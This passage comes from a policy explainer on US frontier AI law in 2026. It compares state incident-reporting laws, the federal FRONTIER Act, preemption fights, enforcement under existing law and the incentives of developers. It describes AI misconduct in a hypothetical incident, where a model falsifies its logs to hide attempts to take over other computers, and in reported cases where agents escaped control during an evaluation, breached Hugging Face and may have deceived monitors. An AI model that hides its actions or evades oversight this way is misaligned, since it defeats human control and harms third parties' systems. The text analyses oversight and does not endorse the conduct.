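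| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same framework and release reports as California; disclosure statement, fee, incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; framework and audits apply only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, release reports, summaries of internal risks, incident reports, annual outside audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
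| California SB 813 | Organizations that want to verify AI systems | Evidence of expertise and credible methods | None | No duty on developers | January 1, 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Standards for auditors in a state registry | None | No duty on developers | Newsom ordered agencies to speed up the work in September 2026 |

The first three laws probably matter well beyond the states that passed them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they are a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate in these states and have little reason to run separate safety programs. Congress could still override these laws.

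### One incident in three states

Suppose it is 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, when all three laws fully apply. Staff at a large developer discover that a model doing routine internal work has been falsifying its activity logs to hide attempts to take over other computers. Nobody was testing for this, and nobody has been hurt. The staff decide that morning that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which makes it the fourth kind of incident under SB 53. If New York and Illinois define such incidents in the same way, the company has these deadlines:

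| State | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Department of Financial Services | Thursday, March 9, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | Thursday, March 9, 9 a.m. |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, March 21 |

Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) names the Illinois recipients. The report to California would give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Once the company has reported to New York and Illinois on Thursday, it gains little by waiting another 12 days to report to California.

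If the model had instead been interfering with a hospital's equipment and putting patients in imminent danger, the company would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to alert the police or another suitable authority in California. The Illinois deadline would also shrink to 24 hours.

Californians might hear nothing about the incident for months, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The first official disclosure could be an anonymized entry in the state's annual report, due on January 1, 2029. If the company's staff had decided that the deception did not materially raise catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not have required an incident report. The company makes that judgment first, so officials may never learn of the deception.

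### The first year of SB 53

The public can read the frameworks and release reports, but not the incident reports or the summaries of internal risks. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted, as CalMatters (2025) explained before the law took effect. As of February 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had posted contact details for submitting reports but had not released its formal reporting system, according to Mondaq's guide. The public will have no official count of reported incidents until the office's first annual summary, which is due on January 1, 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

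The first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards the company's own framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI denied breaking the law.

The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release instead of blaming the criteria. Encode sponsored SB 53 and wants it to be enforceable, but the dispute shows how an unclear framework can protect the company that wrote it. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is not known to have acted on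 the complaint.

The Hugging Face attack in July exposed a larger gap. KQED reported that OpenAI did not have to report it under SB 53 because it caused no injuries or catastrophic harm and happened during a safety evaluation. The lack of such harm rules out three of the act's four kinds of reportable incident. The second reason is weaker, because the act's exception for evaluations appears only in the clause on deception and covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. If the agents deceived OpenAI's monitoring systems and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company may have had a duty to report. In September, Newsom asked for recommendations on adding loss-of-control incidents like this one to the definition of a reportable incident (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders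 AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026)).

When Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16, he relied on older laws. His two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organizations' systems. His complaint's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's reports to his office that it had lost control of agents, and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

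The older laws let the state seek more than the penalties available under SB 53. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He also seeks penalties of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, though the total would depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

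A few days before the suit, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to carrying out SB 53. It calls the act a critical first step whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. It argues that California's early decisions, including which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in frameworks and how to sort incident reports, will shape the results for years. It also recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

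Their account of the law's purpose is a fair standard for judging SB 53. After eleven months, the public had seen little evidence from the confidential reports made under the law. Several contributors have first-hand knowledge of the subject, and some now have a stake in it. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser now works at OpenAI.

### California reconsiders what it dropped

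On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up SB 813 and AB 1405, and gave a new group of experts two months to suggest stronger laws. Their recommendations, which he released on November 18, would bring back much of SB 1047 (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Developers would need independent testing throughout training and release, and a verified way to shut their models down. The state could order them to use it in an emergency. California could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which SB 1047 did not address.

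The baseline standards would change the most, because the attorney general could act against a company for inadequate safeguards even if it had promised nothing better. But a shutdown order would raise the same difficulty with open models as in 2024, and the state would need people who could quickly tell a real emergency from a false alarm.

None of this is law. Wiblin, who campaigns for the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on December 7 and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, but they also controlled both houses in 2024, when SB 1047 passed and a Democratic governor vetoed it.

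## Congress, the effort to override state laws, and existing federal law

Congress could preempt most of the state laws on frontier models, and many of California's new proposals, with a single statute. Its power rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by barring states from regulating a subject. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or when federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave no room for state regulation.

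All of these routes depend on a federal law, and Congress has not given any agency the general authority over frontier models needed to preempt state laws by regulation. A president who dislikes a state's AI law can still ask Congress to override it, challenge it in court under another federal law, or threaten to withhold money from the state, and the Trump administration has tried all three.

### From the 99–1 vote to the December 2025 order

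In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed taking federal funds away from states that enforced AI regulations during a ten-year moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered the amendment that removed the proposal from the budget bill (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without putting any federal safety duty on developers. Supporters next tried and failed to attach preemption to the defense bill for fiscal 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

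Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to form a litigation task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

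No court appears to have struck down a state frontier law under the order, but the administration has had some success by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which opposes preemption, says the new version drops important safety and testing requirements.

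In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back. Other states still went ahead with AI laws after Trump signed the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its audit law the following summer.

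The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also joined the effort, seeking comment in July 2026 on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law and is not binding on courts.

### The proposals of 2026

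On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan text, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI model development for three years while requiring the largest developers to undergo audits every six months.

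Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also have established CAISI in law and given it $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget. LawAI, a legal research group, adds that the draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it a partly regulatory role.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. Because the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, its drafters split most of it into 11 smaller bills (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). They put the safety rules for frontier models in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

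### Who the FRONTIER Act covers and what it requires

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. Their four co-sponsors are Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The bill sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

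| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
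| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill's spending test would cover some companies that the state laws do not. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on training but earned only $60 million would be a large developer under the bill, although its revenue would be below the states' threshold of $500 million a year.

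The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. SB 53 has no such minimum. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could extend the law to those models.

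The verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would check whether a company follows its own framework and judge whether its precautions are adequate, using a definition that compares a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk. This test could be hard to apply. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases can claim enormous benefits, and neither those benefits nor the chance of a catastrophe is easy to measure. The bill leaves each verifier to propose its methods when it applies for a license.

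A verifier would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad result. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was good enough. The listed fines cover failures such as refusing access or not answering a report, so on a plain reading, a developer that answered on time but rejected the advice would not owe a fine for that alone. The government could order a new assessment, or stop the model if the danger was imminent.

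Fines under these parts of the bill can reach $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation regardless of how long the violation lasts.

The bill would also close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed in California's law, by treating loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. The bill does not define loss of control, but if the attack qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by about July 23.

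### How the government could stop a model

Section 8 would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to halt or restrict a frontier model, including one that a company uses only internally. The model would have to present an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. The process would run as follows:

1. The secretary tells the developer about the problem and gives it a chance to respond and fix it, unless the danger is too urgent.
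2. The secretary issues a provisional order that states its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The order lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary issues a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and needs fresh findings for each renewal.
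5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

A company that violated an order could be fined $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used this process on Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 12, Anthropic would have received written reasons and instructions for restoring the model. Lutnick's actual letter did not include those instructions. But the provisional order could have lasted until July 27, and the bill bars courts from reviewing such an order before it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds. The actual controls ended after 18 days, so the bill would probably have given Anthropic no more help from a judge than it had in June.

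The bill makes Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Section 8 is meant to replace improvised orders with a fixed procedure, but officials could avoid it by giving a different reason for a restriction. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users might obtain the models. A future secretary could cite the same risk and argue that Section 8 did not apply.

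### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. Unlike the freeze in the June draft, this override has no expiry date.

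Section 9 would let states keep their general laws, protections for children and rules for businesses that use AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on ordinary unfair competition and nuisance law. A state requirement that developers be able to shut a model down might also survive, since it doesn't involve disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. The bill could therefore override the states' lighter duties but leave room for some of the strictest ones California is considering.

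In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal law. However, a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could file first and settle cheaply.

The timing also creates a gap, because Section 9 has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and verifiers would start work even later. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready.

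### The bill's position in December 2026

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Neither is known to have happened. The bill remains with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. It will expire when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

Trahan has moved away from the version she introduced. On November 19 she released a summary of changes that would turn the override into "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her revised version would also require disclosures and audits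 when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

The rival proposals differ most in what they would do to the states and who would do the testing:

- Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a Senate draft from March 2026, would preempt only state laws that conflict with it. It would also require audits of high-risk systems for political bias, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.
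- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would put testing in the Energy Department and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without taking part.
- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have a plan with support from both parties, but in November they had published only an outline.

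### Why the bills stall

Most of these talks concern a trade in which developers would accept federal duties and Congress would override state laws. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed an early version in his draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which paired transparency requirements with a three-year "learning period" free of many state rules. The June 2026 draft paired audits with a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act combines more federal oversight with a narrower but permanent override.

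The federal duties are easier to agree on than what states may do afterward. Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat from Silicon Valley, says large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. Under floor preemption, a developer would have to follow both the federal rules and stricter ones in California or Illinois. If the federal law were a ceiling, states could not respond to a new danger until Congress did. Fiefia objected even to a temporary freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

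The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about the FRONTIER Act, which applies only to companies that train very large models. The case for uniformity is also weaker for these companies because the three main state laws are already similar.

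EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. This would protect the public at least as well as current state laws do, but companies could still face new state laws, and avoiding those is much of what they want from preemption.

Delay makes it harder to trade federal duties on developers for preemption of state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom as saying, "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption." Each new state law gives the states more to lose and makes the federal duties less of a concession by developers, who already have to meet similar duties in the largest states. The six signatories of the White House Accord have promised only that putting its terms into law "may make sense" over time.

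The November elections probably helped the supporters of a federal floor. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. A stronger bill can now pass the House more easily, but Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats, so under current rules they need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could still veto it. Incoming Democratic committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI, which would take some of their jurisdiction.

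### What existing federal law already reaches

While Congress negotiates, investigators and private plaintiffs are using laws it passed long before frontier models existed.

| Law or inquiry | What would count as a breach | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Deceiving consumers, or harming them through an unfair practice | An order to change practices; fines if the company breaks that order |
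| Senator Hawley's probe | Defying a subpoena or knowingly giving false answers | Contempt of Congress, with up to a year in prison; up to five years for false statements |
| Private antitrust suits | An agreement between competitors that unreasonably restrains trade | Three times the plaintiffs' losses, legal fees and a court order to stop |
| Securities law | Misleading investors about something important, or omitting a required disclosure | SEC penalties, investors' lawsuits and, for willful fraud, prosecution |

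Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. The commission can demand documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. It could base a case on a false safety claim or on an unfair practice, which is one that causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A company that let AI agents break into other people's systems might meet that test, though the FTC would have to show substantial harm.

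The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It can negotiate a settlement order, often lasting 20 years, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order. A settlement with a frontier developer could require outside audits similar to those in the Accord, and the company could then face penalties for skipping them.

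Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A senator cannot fine a company for poor safeguards, but an inquiry can put documents and testimony on the public record. Companies do not have to comply with a letter requesting them unless a committee issues a subpoena. Hawley's party loses control of Senate committees in January. Democrats plan their own oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents, so the questioning will probably continue under Democratic chairs.

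The antitrust suits test whether developers can lawfully agree to slow down. Each company can pause its own training, but an agreement between rivals to delay better models could restrict competition much like an agreement to limit production. Executives' public statements that the industry should slow down are weak evidence by themselves, because the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. If they prove one, good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

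Antitrust law gives companies more freedom to share information about jailbreaks or develop a common safety test than to agree on a pause, as long as they do not use this work to hide an agreement to limit output. They may also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all developers, because antitrust law generally protects petitions to the government. The FRONTIER Act as introduced contains no antitrust exemption for developers, so passing it would not settle whether they can agree on a pause themselves.

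Securities law bars companies that list shares, including Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, from misleading investors about important risks. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule, they must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A company preparing to sell shares to the public must describe its main risks, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

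These duties protect investors, who may not care about the same incidents as the public does. The 2023 rule concerns threats to a company's own systems and data. If a developer's AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital's owner, if publicly listed, might have to disclose the intrusion, but the developer might not. A very large developer could also decide not to tell investors about a model's dangerous escape because it was too small to affect the company's finances.

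## What companies, officials and advocates stand to gain

Securities law, like most rules that touch frontier AI, leaves a developer to judge whether a problem is serious enough to report. A simple model of such decisions treats the company as a business comparing two costs. It keeps a costly promise when

pL ≥ c

where c is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that someone who can penalize the company notices a breach, and L is what the company would then lose in fines, customers, contracts and share value.

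Suppose a developer has promised to run extra tests before each release. Keeping the promise for its newest model would cost $100 million in delayed sales, and getting caught breaking it would cost $1 billion. These figures and those in the table are invented. Keeping the promise pays if p, the chance of getting caught, is at least 10%, because 10% of $1 billion is $100 million.

| Situation | c | p | pL, if L is $1 billion | Does keeping the promise pay? |
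|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strong rival, no outside auditor | $100 million | 15% | $150 million | Yes |
| A rival releases a better model | $300 million | 15% | $150 million | No |
| The rival is still ahead, but an outside auditor publishes its findings | $300 million | 40% | $400 million | Yes |

A company loses more by delaying a release when a rival has released a model, because customers leave during the delay. An audit makes a penalty more likely, but only if the findings reach someone who can impose one. Auditors under the White House Accord report to a committee of the company's board, so they may raise the chance of a penalty much less than an auditor who publishes its findings.

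Existing fines look small in this model. If a promise cost $100 million to keep, avoiding one $1 million fine under SB 53 would not make it worth keeping, even if the company were certain to be caught breaking it. The proposed FRONTIER Act would fine companies daily for defying an order to halt a model, and those fines would reach $100 million in ten days. For now, most of L has to come from customers, investors and displeased officials.

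The model leaves out a lot. Managers may keep a promise because they believe in it, and nobody knows p or L very precisely. A company can also change a promise instead of breaking it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic lost some trust, but a long pause would probably have hurt it much more.

### What developers weigh

A planned stock listing can raise both L and c. Bove reports that Anthropic has filed paperwork to go public and is racing OpenAI to list. Bove also reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. A 1% fall from that valuation would be almost $10 billion, so L can rise because a scandal that frightened investors could cost far more than any fine. c can rise because investors also want growth, and a company about to sell shares has more to lose by holding back its best model. Bove adds that the listing could be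 hindered by hostility from the administration or by the risk that officials will shut off Anthropic's models again.

Officials can also use federal contracts to punish a company, by taking business elsewhere, either for breaking a promise or for keeping one. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defense work after the company held to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Companies that fear liability have a reason to keep their promises vague and to ask for legal protection. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

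Rules that bind every developer reduce c, because no rival can take a company's customers while it waits. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic said it hoped its work with officials would become "the basis for systematic rules for the whole industry". The model predicts that a company that expects to spend heavily on safety anyway will want such rules, whether or not it also cares about the public.

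### Why a company backs one law and resists a stricter one

A company can sincerely ask for regulation and still oppose many regulatory bills, because some would cost it far more than others. SB 53's main duty added little to Anthropic's costs because the company had already been publishing a safety framework for two years when it endorsed the bill in September 2025. A law that let officials set the safety standard or shut a model down could cost Anthropic far more, especially if it had the most capable model.

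| Company | What it has supported | What it has opposed or resisted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models | Regulation by the states; it had concerns about SB 53 |
| Anthropic | SB 53, other state laws, and a government power to block dangerous models | Shutdown orders without a clear statutory process |
| Google | Voluntary testing by CAISI; the Accord | Copyright limits on the data it trains on |
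| Meta | The Accord | State AI bills; it was the last major US developer without a CAISI agreement in June 2026 |
| xAI | Voluntary testing by CAISI; the Accord | Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which it challenged in court |

The companies disagree most clearly over state regulation. OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic also supports state efforts such as those in New York and California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). OpenAI's position is easy to defend on the merits, since one well-funded federal tester could do better work than several state offices. Federal-only regulation would also spare the company stricter rules in California, and its public statements are consistent with either motive.

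Meta has put the most money into fighting state AI rules. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that the company gave $45 million to a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, to oppose state AI bills. By June, Meta's political network had spent only $1.9 million, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The unspent money may still make legislators hesitate to sponsor AI bills.

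Google asked for exemptions to train on copyrighted material, according to the Brennan Center. Frontier AI companies want more from Washington than particular safety policies, so a company may make concessions on testing to get help with copyright, chips or electricity.

### What officials gain

The Accord gave Trump a public safety agreement without a vote in Congress or a regulation that a court could strike down. Bargaining case by case also leaves his officials free to treat the next company differently. But if a model does serious harm, voters may blame the White House for an arrangement the president described as self-policing.

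Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Microsoft gave $750,000, according to the Brennan Center. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*. A donor might expect a friendlier negotiation than a critic would get, even though the Brockmans' gift did not stop the administration from asking OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6.

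Agencies gain access, staff and budgets. CAISI depends on developers for access, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, though no public evidence shows that this is why it stopped publishing its reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security needs developers' goodwill less because it can restrict a model by letter.

State legislators can build a national career on an AI law. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state laws, both won U.S. House seats in November. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary after the industry spent heavily against him. Sponsors need the governor's signature to have a law to campaign on, which gives them a reason to accept a weaker bill.

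### Investors, cloud providers and auditors

Investors in AI companies generally gain from fast releases and low compliance costs. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz holds a large stake in OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times reports, and its founders are the largest donors to the main super PAC network against strict regulation. The firm would benefit if the network succeeded, but its founders may also believe their claim that regulation slows innovation.

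Cloud providers sell computing power to developers, so they earn more when developers train and run larger models. They also have their own customers and systems to protect. Amazon's researchers reported the flaw in Fable 5 while Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, so a financial stake does not always stop a supplier from reporting problems.

Illinois's law requiring audits will bring auditors regular business, and the FRONTIER Act would create national demand. Desai describes a package that accounting and AI assurance bodies already offer, combining a standard examination of a company's security controls with a certification for AI agents, including new tests every quarter. She also wants audits to be affordable for smaller developers, which would protect competition and give firms like hers more clients.

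An auditor can want strict standards for its profession and still go easy on a client that could hire someone else next year. If the auditor is lenient, p falls even though the company has paid for an audit.

### Staff who move between the laboratories and government

An official who hopes for a job at an AI lab may hesitate to anger it. Elizabeth Kelly went to Anthropic after leading CAISI, but nothing public suggests that she went easy on the company.

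The White House appears to have objected to Collin Burns's ties to Anthropic more than to industry ties in general. Before it pushed him out of CAISI, it had chosen two technology investors as advisers, David Sacks as AI czar and Sriram Krishnan as senior AI adviser. The Associated Press points out that their expertise was in investing rather than in evaluating models. Both stepped down in 2026, but Sacks still sits on the president's technology advisory council.

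### Advocates and their funders

Public First is the largest political network favoring stricter AI rules. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The law does not require the nonprofit to name its donors, so the public can't see where much of the rest came from.

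Leading the Future, the main network on the other side, has a nonprofit, Build American AI, with the same privilege. Build American AI opposes state rules and has urged Congress to adopt the White House's plan to override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. A third nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, supports the White House's approach and has pledged to spend $100 million, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*.

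Civil-rights and consumer groups such as Upturn and the Electronic Privacy Information Center are more concerned with privacy, discrimination and consumer protection than with catastrophic risk. They can support the same bill as a safety group and then disagree about what to concede. A ban on state AI laws in return for strong frontier audits might satisfy a group worried about bioweapons, but civil-rights and consumer groups could lose the state protections they care about most.

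Some consumer groups have focused on tracing the industry's political spending. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) found that crypto, AI, technology and online betting companies had spent $294 million on the midterms by June. That was 57% of all reported corporate spending on federal elections, though the $294 million combines several industries with different aims.

Advocacy groups that depend on donations benefit when their cause looks urgent, and those that depend on Anthropic may find it awkward to criticize the company. Advocates also sometimes overstate their case. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, in Spanish, as saying that "all the money" is on the side of no regulation, but Public First's fundraising contradicts that claim.

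### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Their filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, or $5.79 million in all. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using a tax-law definition of lobbying while the other two used the definition in the lobbying statute.

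Anthropic reported spending $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). That brings their nine-month totals to $5.64 million and $3.75 million. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, though its lobbying covers many subjects besides AI. Fortune (2026) found that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists early in the year, more than one for every two members of Congress.

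OpenAI's lobbying filings listed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and mechanisms for safety oversight among their subjects. Anthropic's included export controls, children's online safety and who pays for data centers' electricity. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that naming a bill in a filing does not show whether the company supported it, and that the amount spent does not show whether the lobbying worked. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, told the Financial Times that companies were seeking government support for their business as much as trying to deter regulation.

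### The super PACs and the 2026 elections

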